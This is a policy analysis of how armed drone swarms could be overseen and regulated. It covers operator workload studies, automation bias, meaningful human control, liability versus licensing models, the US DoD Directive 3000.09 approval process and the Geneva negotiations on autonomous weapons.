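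Cummings and Mitchell studied these delays in a simulation where an operator supervised four highly automated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Including waiting time cut predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The cut was still 36 per cent under "management by exception", in which software acts unless the operator objects. Putting the human on the loop therefore saves some work, but the operator still has to notice that something is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell present even the refined formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

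The difference between having a reviewer in the loop and on the loop matters most when a unit has too few reviewers. With one reviewer for the 100 drones, a swarm that needs approval to strike makes at most six strikes, and the other 94 drones don't fire. If the reviewer is on the loop, those 94 drones strike without anyone having looked at their targets. A regulator who expects units to be short of staff, as they often will be in war, should therefore pay close attention to what the drones do when a reviewer doesn't respond.

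Slowing the attack is another remedy. If the drones can circle for an extra minute, each reviewer can handle 12 and the unit needs only nine people. A licence could cap the number of strikes per reviewer per minute. But circling drains the drones' batteries and gives the enemy more time to shoot them down.

A fixed legal ratio of drones to operators would work less well, because the number of drones one person can handle varies so much with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's early experiments with simulated search robots, the gains from adding robots levelled off at about eight. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, operators controlled between one and 12 aircraft. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality system for supervising inspection drones, each drone needed a person about once every 263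 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds. The researchers chose fleets of five, ten and 15 drones for their main study. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to define a universal limit.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held at a mock town on the US Army base at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concludes that one person can.

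The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander released the phases of the team's prepared mission plan one by one and did not drive individual vehicles. To respond to events, the commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let software choose the robots. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and adjusting it to the conditions.

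A chest strap and a microphone recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm estimated workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, were high enough to count as overload. The commanders completed missions in shifts of up to three and a half hours, sometimes in high winds and with a failing radio network.

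The result is an imperfect guide to what ordinary soldiers could do. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system. Because of rain, the team ran four of the 12 shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Even at the training site, the totals mixed real and simulated vehicles. On 16 November, for example, the commander used 103 different vehicles after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload, which is probably a major part of the job, using a model of someone supervising a single aircraft.

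There were also short periods of intense work, despite the low average. On 16 November the team launched as many robots as it could in front of visitors, and 70 of the 432 estimates in the first 35 minutes, or 16 per cent, showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload in the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to issue orders through a faulty system. Adams considers such spells acceptable because they pass, which is reasonable for a three-hour search of a town. But if 100 drones reach their targets within a minute, four minutes of overload could cover the entire attack.

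The commanders' comments suggest that the system worked because they could leave individual robots alone. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to pick them one at a time. On another occasion, the commander said "We were flying blind" about a display whose positions were at least half a minute out of date.

The main gap for armed swarms is that nobody had to judge a real target. The organisers marked hostile fighters, non-combatants and high-value targets with printed codes, which the robots' software read and looked up in a table. A commander never had to work out from a blurred image whether someone was carrying a rocket launcher or a length of pipe. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software recognising real objects might make more errors and add to the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises,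 but poor images and limited bandwidth made it little use outdoors. Without pictures, a person can't check whether the software has identified a target correctly.

OFFSET therefore supports the claim that one trained person can oversee the mission plan of about 100 robots, but it provides no evidence that one person can review 100 strikes. Even for the plan, "one person" leaves out many of the staff involved. Adams's team had safety spotters in the field and people to change batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, describes five separate roles, each with about as much work as one person could handle without overload. That team's commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm.

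### What smaller experiments measured

Hunt and colleagues studied one part of the job, keeping track of many drones at once. In two online experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. The researchers compared answers given after the number of drones changed between clips with answers for clips that showed the same number but followed no change. Accuracy was lower after an increase of eight drones and higher after a decrease of eight. Changes of two drones had little effect on accuracy, but after a decrease of two, people tended to report a workload equal to or higher than when the number had stayed the same.

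This matters for swarms because drones crash, return to recharge or join from other groups. A reviewer who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may do worse than someone who has watched the same number throughout. Hunt and colleagues caution that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems.

In an earlier experiment, *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder and became more emotionally aroused as the number of active robots rose. Maps of the whole swarm can reduce workload, according to research reviewed by Hunt and colleagues, but operators often still want to see individual robots, for instance to diagnose a fault. To review strikes, they would need that individual view every time, because an average over many targets can't show that one of them is an ambulance.

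Other recent studies test new ways of giving orders. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm by moving their bodies. They finished 19.4 per cent faster than with an ordinary transmitter, with no detected difference in accuracy or total workload. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers planned a swarm's tasks with a language model's help, then rated their workload and the system's usability. They were under more pressure when a plan failed and they had to return to the model.

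These experiments measured watching, steering and planning. None of them tested whether people could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, so they can't show that a reviewer with a manageable workload makes good decisions rather than approving everything without looking.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Cummings and Mitchell identify both automation bias and operators losing track of the situation as significant problems when software takes over more of the work. Operators with too little to do can also become bored and complacent. When something unusual happens, they may not understand it well enough to tell whether the software is working correctly.

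Fan-out does not measure this problem and can make it look like an improvement. If reviewers trust the software so much that they spend one second on each strike instead of ten, the basic formula gives 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60 drones per reviewer. Two people could then supervise all 100 drones, and the unit would appear to need 15 fewer reviewers.

Suppose the software has misidentified five of the 100 targets. A careful reviewer who rejects four of the five and approves everything else allows one wrongful strike, while a reviewer with strong automation bias who rejects only one allows four. The careful reviewer approves 96 strikes and the biased one 99, so their approval logs would look almost the same. An authority could tell them apart by running a trial at the pace of a real attack, inserting known false targets and counting how many each reviewer rejects. It should also count the genuine targets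 they reject, since a reviewer could reject every false target by rejecting everything.

### Whether limits set in advance are real control

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, notes that governments and experts also use other terms, such as "appropriate levels of human judgement". All of these terms imply that people must keep some control over the use of force in specific attacks. The disagreement is about how and when people should exercise that control, and swarms sharpen the disagreement because there are so many strikes to control.

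Critics argue that human supervision of a large swarm would be mostly nominal. Longo (2026) writes in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that putting a human in the loop of a disaster-response drone swarm is not enough unless people can understand, contest and answer for what the system does. The display filters and ranks information before the operator sees it. Organisations then reduce the duty of oversight to prompts on a dashboard, leaving the operator formally responsible but with no practical chance to interrupt or disagree. When something goes wrong, the operator tends to be blamed.

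Longo's report reviews existing literature, mostly on civil uses, and doesn't measure how often this happens. But the staffing figures make it plausible for armed swarms, because a unit that needs 17 reviewers for one attack has a strong incentive to shorten the reviews. The argument is weaker for a swarm whose drones can wait, or for a small one, since one person can spend 20 seconds on each of three drones in a minute.

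Defenders of advance limits reply that control has never required someone to watch every effect of a weapon. A gun crew can't steer a shell after firing it, but it has chosen the place, the time and the number of rounds. They argue that a commander who restricts a swarm to a certain area, period and type of target has likewise made the decisions that matter. The comparison holds only in part, because a shell is meant to land where the crew aimed it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

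Boulanin and colleagues count limits set in advance as a form of human control. They distinguish three types of measure: limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings (for example, by keeping civilians out of the area), and supervision by someone who can intervene. In their view, the law requires the user to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them. But they call for combining all three types, so their study gives little support for replacing supervision with limits set in advance.

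Software can also enforce limits during flight. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the American company MSBAI. AI models propose actions, and a separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it happens. People set the constraints and can override the system. MSBAI has used it to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft, though its main applications are in engineering and space operations. This kind of automated check would cover all 100 strikes without requiring 17 reviewers.

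It would work better for some limits than for others. A drone can check its position and clock against the permitted area and time, unless jamming has corrupted its navigation. A limit on the type of target is much weaker. If the recognition software mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle, a rule that permits attacks on armoured vehicles will not prevent the strike. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that an AI model can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and therefore leave the final decision to something independent, such as a validated physical simulation. It is hard to see what comparable check could determine whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

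A limit on the number of strikes causes a different problem in a decentralised swarm. Suppose the limit is 40, and jamming splits the swarm in two before any drone has attacked. If each half keeps its own count, the swarm could make 80 strikes. The designers can prevent this by dividing the 40 strikes among the drones before launch, so that the limit holds even if the radio links fail. This makes the swarm less flexible, because a drone can't use the allowance of one that has crashed.

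In the earlier example, the software misidentifies five targets in 100. If strikes are capped at 40 and not reviewed, about two wrongful strikes would be expected. Careful review of all 100 targets leaves one, and biased review leaves four. A strict cap can therefore protect civilians better than poor review, but it also prevents most of the legitimate strikes. Careful review leads to fewer wrongful strikes than the cap and allows more legitimate ones, if the unit can find enough reviewers and give them enough time.

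Relying on limits is easiest to justify where the surroundings are simple, such as open sea with only warships in it. If the attack is short and no civilians can enter the area, the commander can predict the effects fairly well, and reviewing each target adds little. In a town, the same limits restrict how many mistakes the swarm can make, but they don't help anyone recognise a mistake before a drone strikes. A person there needs to examine each target, or approve a small group after seeing every target in it.

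## Prohibition unless approved, and the reasons for it

Human review and operating limits protect civilians only if the law can make armies and companies adopt them. Suppose a company has built a new armed swarm and nobody yet knows how it will behave over a town. Whether the swarm may fly in the meantime depends on whether the company must prove that it is safe or a regulator must prove that it is dangerous.

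### Five regimes and the burden of proof

| Regime | May a new swarm operate? | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom with liability afterwards | Yes, at once | The victim: that this swarm caused the harm |
| Notification | Yes, once the operator has told the authority | The authority: that there is a reason to stop it |
| Default prohibition with licences | Only after approval | The applicant: that the swarm is safe enough |
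| Ban on one class, limits on the rest | Not in the banned class; otherwise within the limits | The accuser: that the swarm belongs to the banned class or broke a limit |
| Total ban | No | The accuser: only that it is a swarm |

The law usually deals with digital technology by imposing liability after harm occurs. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) gives nuclear technology and human cloning as exceptions, where societies impose conditions before anyone may develop the technology. To establish liability, victims often have to show that the other side was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, but victims still have to trace the harm to somebody.

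Notification and licensing both begin with a form sent to an authority, but they sit near opposite ends of the spectrum that *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes, which runs from complete exemption to complete prohibition. Under notification, anyone may carry on an activity until the authority objects, while under licensing nobody may begin until it agrees. A small change in wording can move a scheme from one end towards the other. If a licensing scheme gives the authority 30 days to answer and counts silence as consent, it becomes notification with a waiting period, and a swarm that nobody has examined may fly on day 31.

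The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. It is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would let the remaining weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its counter-example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon that searches for such buses may find one after it has returned to civilian use.

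Under a partial ban, much of the argument is about which class a weapon belongs to. An inspector with access to the software can check fairly easily whether a swarm's target profiles include people. Unpredictability is much harder for an outsider to prove, especially where it comes from emergent behaviour, so a ban that requires the accuser to prove it would seldom stop anyone. A government could combine the ban with licences, requiring developers to show that their swarms are predictable. In its paper, the ICRC supports requiring weapons to be tested in realistic and varied conditions, but it does not propose a licensing authority.

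### When approval in advance works better than liability

The economic case for approval in advance starts from the weaknesses of lawsuits. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors for choosing between regulation and liability: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

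Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into a formula. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. It owns assets y, and if there is an accident, victims sue with probability q. Society would want the party to minimise x + p(x) × h. Under liability, the party instead minimises

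x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a company that owns $50 million could cause an accident that does $200 million of harm, and there is an even chance that the victims would sue. The company then takes only as much care as it would to avoid a loss of $25 million, an eighth of the real harm. A court could double the damages to $400 million to make up for the suits that victims never bring, but the company could still pay only $50 million.

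Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because the regulator can't see how dangerous each party is and so sets one standard for everyone. As a result, safe parties spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Liability alone works best if parties are always sued and can pay in full for the harm they cause, regulation alone works best if they are very unlikely to pay, and a combination works best in between. A licensing authority that examines every application learns more about each party than Shavell's regulator does, but it has to pay for the examinations.

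Armed swarms meet the condition about payment, though the reason depends on who uses them. A start-up could not pay for the harm if its 100 drones attacked the wrong crowd, so its y in the formula is too small, and no payment could bring back the people killed. A government could pay, but its q is too small because courts seldom let foreign civilians sue a state over its conduct in combat. A crop-spraying swarm does not meet the condition, because if its chemicals drift onto a neighbour's field, the neighbour knows whom to sue and ordinary insurance can cover the loss.

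It is also difficult to establish who is responsible for a wrongful strike. The strike may result from one company's drones, another's planning software and limits that an officer set, and each can blame the others. The ICRC warns that armed groups and criminals may acquire autonomous weapons that target people. This is a limited argument for licensing, because someone who expects to escape a lawsuit is unlikely to apply for a licence. Licensing can restrain such users only through the companies that supply them, and only if the authorities can detect illegal sales.

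The maker knows its own code and its failed tests, which favours liability, because liability leaves decisions about care to the better-informed party. But in an extension of the model, Shavell considers risks that only the regulator knows about. An authority that receives accident reports from every maker might notice that one jamming technique disrupts swarms from five companies, when each company has seen only one odd failure. Perhaps neither side knows the risks of emergent behaviour until someone runs trials, and a default prohibition gives the developer a reason to run them before use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly notes that approval rules for advanced AI models require the developer to present a safety case, which is a reasoned demonstration that the system is safe enough.

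Liability costs less to administer than licensing, because courts and lawyers are needed only after someone has been harmed, while a licensing authority reviews safe swarms as well as dangerous ones. This difference matters more when the rules cover thousands of farmers than when they cover a few makers of armed swarms.

It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects on others become clear only after they have begun, when stopping them is costly. Armed swarms fit this description well. After a bad strike, a government can ground its own drones but can't recall exported software that a buyer has copied.

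The case for advance approval is strong for armed swarms and weak for most civil ones. Even supporters of licensing want to use it sparingly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposes licences for the most capable AI models, would require them only for activities that could do large-scale harm and that other rules seem unable to control. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises "caution and restraint" with licences in general.

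### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how the best regime depends on the amount of harm. Developers apply to use 100 swarms. Ninety-five are useful and worth 2 units each. The other five are dangerous, and each does D units of harm. Reviewing an application costs 0.5 units. Review stops 80 per cent of the dangerous swarms, but also 10 per cent of the useful ones.

If all 100 swarms operate freely, the 95 useful ones each produce 2 units of benefit and the 5 dangerous ones each do D units of harm, so the net benefit is 95 × 2 − 5D = 190 − 5D. Under licensing, an average of 85.5 useful swarms and one dangerous swarm are approved, and the reviews cost 50 units, so the net benefit is 171 − 50 − D = 121 − D. A total ban produces neither benefit nor harm.

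| Harm from each dangerous swarm (D) | Freedom | Licensing | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 − 25 = **165** | 121 − 5 = 116 | 0 |
| 20 | 190 − 100 = 90 | 121 − 20 = **101** | 0 |
| 200 | 190 − 1,000 = −810 | 121 − 200 = −79 | **0** |

Freedom is the best policy when D is below 17.25, licensing is best from there up to 121, and a total ban is best above 121. Above 121, the one dangerous swarm that passes review does more harm than the value of the approved useful swarms (171) minus the cost of the reviews (50).

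A partial ban can change the last result. Suppose that ten of the 100 swarms attack people directly, and that these ten include four of the five dangerous swarms. The state bans all ten and requires licences for the rest. Of the 89 useful swarms that remain, 80.1 pass review on average, and the one remaining dangerous swarm has a 20 per cent chance of passing. With D at 200, the total is 160.2 − 45 − 40 = 75.2, which is better than a total ban. But this works only if the banned class includes most of the dangerous swarms. If the five were spread evenly over all 100, the same policy would lose 71.1 units.

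The example is simplified in ways that matter in practice. It assumes that every developer applies for approval and that liability never leads a developer to abandon a dangerous design. It also measures deaths and military advantage in the same units, which many people would reject.

### What a swarm licence has to specify

If a navy wanted to use 12 armed drones against warships in a strait, the authority would first have to specify what the licence covers, which can be equipment, an organisation or a single operation. Approving only the equipment is not enough for an armed swarm, because an operator's order can switch the same drones from semi-autonomous to autonomous. The licence should therefore name the naval unit and its trained operators as well as the drone models, the ground station and the software that links them.

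Trials need their own licence because a swarm can also hit the wrong target in a test. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives two American precedents for control at this early stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

To tie approval to one software version, the authority can record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program files that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint should also cover the recognition model and the stored target profiles, because new profiles can change what the swarm attacks even if the rest of the program stays the same. Requiring a full review of every update would discourage the navy from repairing faults, so notification would be enough for a change such as a corrected battery display, while a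 change to the way drones recognise, share out or attack targets would need fresh approval.

The operating limits might allow the 12 drones to search a marked stretch of water for 40 minutes, attack only warships and make at most six strikes. The ICRC also wants users to have an effective way to deactivate the weapon, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, a report on the November talks in Geneva.

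Jamming can make some of these conditions impossible to follow, so the licence has to cover each type of failure separately. If the operator's link fails, the drones might complete strikes approved within the past two minutes and then return. If the drones lose contact with each other, each should keep to its own share of the six strikes. If satellite navigation fails and a drone has no other reliable way to determine its position, it can't determine whether it is still inside the permitted area, so it should disarm. An army will dislike this condition because it lets an enemy stop an attack by jamming one signal. The authority could relax it for drones that have navigated by camera successfully in trials.

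A log should record what each drone sensed, which messages and orders it received, how it was assigned its target and which software it was running. The drones' clocks have to agree, or investigators can't tell which drone reacted to which. An attack drone usually destroys its own log when it explodes, so it has to send a copy to another drone or to the ground beforehand. If jamming prevents this, the record will have gaps. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep a traceability requirement in the Geneva expert group's draft report.

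A licence can end on a fixed date, or the authority can withdraw it early. At expiry, the navy has to show that the swarm still deserves approval, whereas early withdrawal requires the authority to show that something has gone wrong. Biber and Ruhl describe a similar difference in American water law, where withdrawing some general permits requires a public hearing but a permit with a five-year limit simply lapses. The OECD generally prefers inspections, warning that too many time-limited licences can invite corruption and discourage long-term investment. For armed swarms, a short first licence still makes sense, because the first months of use will reveal faults that trials missed. The licence should also allow immediate suspension after a strike on the wrong target or an unreported software change.

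Withdrawing a licence doesn't physically stop the drones. A maker could design them to need a digital key that expires with the licence, but few armies would accept a weapon that might shut down during a war, and an enemy might find a way to trigger the shutdown.

### Delay, capture and routine approval

Delay can wipe out the benefit of licensing. In the worked comparison with D at 20, licensing is only 11 units better than freedom. The approved useful swarms are worth 171 units, so freedom does better if waiting for approval reduces their value by more than about 6 per cent. Authorities also have a motive to be slow. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which a regulator who expects others to judge its decisions with hindsight limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information.

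One reply is to reserve full review for the swarms that need it. Biber and Ruhl recommend individual permits for high-risk activities that vary greatly from case to case. For low-risk activities that vary little, they favour general permits, which let anyone who meets published conditions go ahead. Crop-spraying swarms over empty fields could have a general permit, while armed swarms in towns would each need their own licence. An armed swarm that operates only at sea falls between the two, because it could do great harm but its missions vary little.

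Another reply is to approve early and watch closely. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a firm that tests its own product and an authority that decides whether to approve it and whether to withdraw it later. They conclude that approval should be easier when a good product brings large benefits to people other than its maker. A country under invasion probably gains far more from a working swarm than the manufacturer earns, so on this reasoning its authority should be lenient. It could license three drones for a month and then more if they perform well. But this reasoning relies on the power to withdraw approval, so it is a poor argument for lenient export licences.

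Capture happens when a licensing body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It may depend on them for expertise, or its staff may hope to work for them later. Henry and colleagues note that since 2005 US aviation regulators have let industry carry out many of the tests and certifications for aircraft. Licensing also favours established companies, which can spread the cost of paperwork over more sales and already know the procedure. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests independent experts, rotation of staff, a waiting period before former regulators may work for the industry, and financial help for small firms.

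These remedies suit a civil authority better than a military one. If a defence ministry both orders a swarm and approves it, a waiting period between jobs does little, because the applicant and the approver already work for the same ministry. The legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked the permit power in general as a "racket". Biber and Ruhl (2014) agree that officials can easily abuse it but reject most of his critique as a caricature. Public consultation and the courts can restrain civil officials, but military secrecy removes much of that protection. An armed-swarm licence therefore needs review by a body outside the procurement chain that can see classified test results, such as one that reports to parliament.

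Licensing can fail through delay or, at the opposite extreme, through routine approval. If the authority in the worked comparison approved every application, the result would be 190 − 50 − 5D, which is always 50 units worse than freedom. The state would pay for reviews that stopped nothing, and a licence might give buyers false confidence. Environmental law has precedents for this. According to Biber and Ruhl, some American surface coal mines received their permits only after the work was done. In *General Permits* (2016), Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette accept the theory behind general permits but argue that agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse them.

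A low refusal rate doesn't prove that an authority approves everything, because developers may fix or abandon dangerous designs before they apply. An outside auditor could check this better by submitting a few test applications with known faults, such as a swarm whose strike limit doubles when jamming splits it in two, and counting how many the authority catches.

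## Military approval rules and the Geneva negotiations

The US Department of Defense comes closest to licensing armed swarms. Under its Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and another three approvals before any unit receives them. This works like a default prohibition, except that the applicant and the authority belong to the same department. No international body has a similar approval process. In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed on elements for a future instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding.

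### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires these approvals:

| Stage | Officials who must all approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

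Between the two rounds, the developers test the weapon. It must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon meets these standards, but its general policy leaves officials to set the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

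A modified weapon goes through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from what officials reviewed that the original approval no longer covers it.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant for autonomous use
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target only equipment
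- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, also only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for instance by jamming a radar

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The programme must record in writing why its weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but the exemption rule doesn't require the senior officials to confirm the reasoning. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed platforms at all. An unarmed scout drone therefore needs no approval by itself, though officials could hardly judge an attack swarm without examining the scout that finds its targets.

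A programme can also avoid the senior review if the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it for urgent military need, though the Deputy Secretary can't waive the legal review. For swarms, the waiver is probably the widest gap in the procedure, because commanders are most likely to call a new weapon urgent during a war, when nobody has had time to test it properly.

Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the directive three weeks after it took effect. The organization accepted that the Defense Department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks. The directive also binds only that department, so an intelligence agency or border force could acquire an armed swarm without following its rules.

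### An attacking swarm and a defending swarm

Suppose the US Army wants a swarm of 30 armed drones that can search a mountain valley for armoured vehicles and attack them without human approval. The swarm also has a second mode, in which an operator approves every strike. A weapon with both modes needs the senior review, even if the Army promises to use only the second.

After the first approval, the developers run trials, including some under jamming. If drones that have lost their links can no longer keep to the commander's limits, they have to break off, because they can't contact an operator. The officials then decide whether to field the swarm against armoured vehicles in valleys. If the Army later wants to use it in a town or against gun crews, it will probably have to go through the first approval again.

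An increase from 30 drones to 60 is a harder case because swarm size isn't among the changes the directive lists, even though a larger swarm may behave in ways the smaller one never did. Test officials can ask for more trials after a design change, but the three senior officials might never see the results.

The Army could avoid the senior review by removing the autonomous mode. If a software update later restored that mode, the swarm would need the review, because the directive expressly includes autonomous weapons made from non-autonomous ones.

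Suppose the Air Force buys 20 interceptor drones to protect an air base. The drones divide incoming attack drones among themselves and ram them, and an operator can call off the interceptors. This swarm is exempt because it defends a staffed base against massed attacks and targets only equipment. It remains exempt even if the interceptors wait some distance from the base, since the exemption includes networked defence.

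Small changes to the mission would end the exemption. It would not cover interceptors that flew on to attack the crew launching the raid. Nor would it cover the defence of an unstaffed fuel depot, because the wording refers to installations with personnel. The effect of jamming is harder to determine. An operator who has lost the link can't call off the drones, but the exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, so it might still apply if the link is lost in battle.

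The Geneva characterisation, with its capability test, would normally cover the interceptors too, although they need no senior review in Washington.

The Pentagon is trying to buy counter-drone weapons faster. A November memorandum aims to reform the department's slow approval of these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### Changes ordered in 2026

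On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Public accounts do not make clear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The steps described above come from the 2023 version, and an update could change any of them.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster but requires the systems they adopt to respect the chain of command. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists reliability and controllability among the memorandum's aims. Neither article mentions any plan to abolish the senior review.

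An update could also broaden the directive. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, a program that assigns targets to a swarm could need approval before anyone connected it to a particular drone.

In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how commanders decide what to attack. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a shift from systems in which a person initiates an action to systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

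This passage shows what military planners expect. Large swarms give them an obvious reason to expect it, because approving every strike takes so many people. The passage does not approve any weapon, however, because doctrine guides commanders in planning attacks, while the directive governs which autonomous weapons they receive.

The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines but, as NDTV notes, doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. But a swarm with a fully autonomous mode would depart from what the department says it does now.

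### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many other states have no equivalent of the senior review, but they are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, the article requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews before the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

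An Article 36 review is a much weaker check than a licence. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result, and the protocol sets up no authority that could reject the weapon. The review also covers only legality. A licensing authority might approve a swarm but limit it to ten drones instead of 30 until it had performed well for a year. A lawyer reviewing the weapon has no reason to demand such a limit.

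Swarms make the review harder because it is less clear what the lawyers are reviewing. Suppose a state has cleared a bomber that attacks coordinates supplied by a person, then installs software that lets a scout drone supply them instead. The bomb and the airframe are the same, but the earlier review assumed that a person would choose the target. A useful second review would need results from trials of the whole group, including trials in which drones lost contact.

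States have not agreed on when an update to a weapon calls for another review. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, asked states to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. A week after the group adopted its final report, France listed reviews of modified weapons among the elements still missing, and the United States said the group had needed more time to agree on them, according to the United Nations transcript. Manufacturers can update a swarm's software between missions, so an unclear rule on modifications could leave the swarm operating without an up-to-date review for most of its working life.

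### Congress, Britain and the suppliers

A directive is less durable than a statute because a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. Congress has so far mostly demanded information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

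Bills on human authorisation go further. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have denied funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it would not have applied to swarms with conventional weapons.

A law on conventional weapons would have to specify what a person must authorise. The broad definition in Senate bill S.4697 would include most armed swarms. If a law with that definition required a person to authorise every strike, the 30 drones in the valley would need 30 decisions. If it required authorisation only for the use of force in general, one order before launch could be enough.

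The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It explicitly allows people to meet this requirement either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its parameters in advance. Read literally, the policy would permit a swarm that nobody watched, provided its operating limits suited the situation. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could allow something similar.

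Companies can impose their own restrictions. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, wanted its Pentagon contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to NDTV. Defense Secretary Hegseth replied that the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

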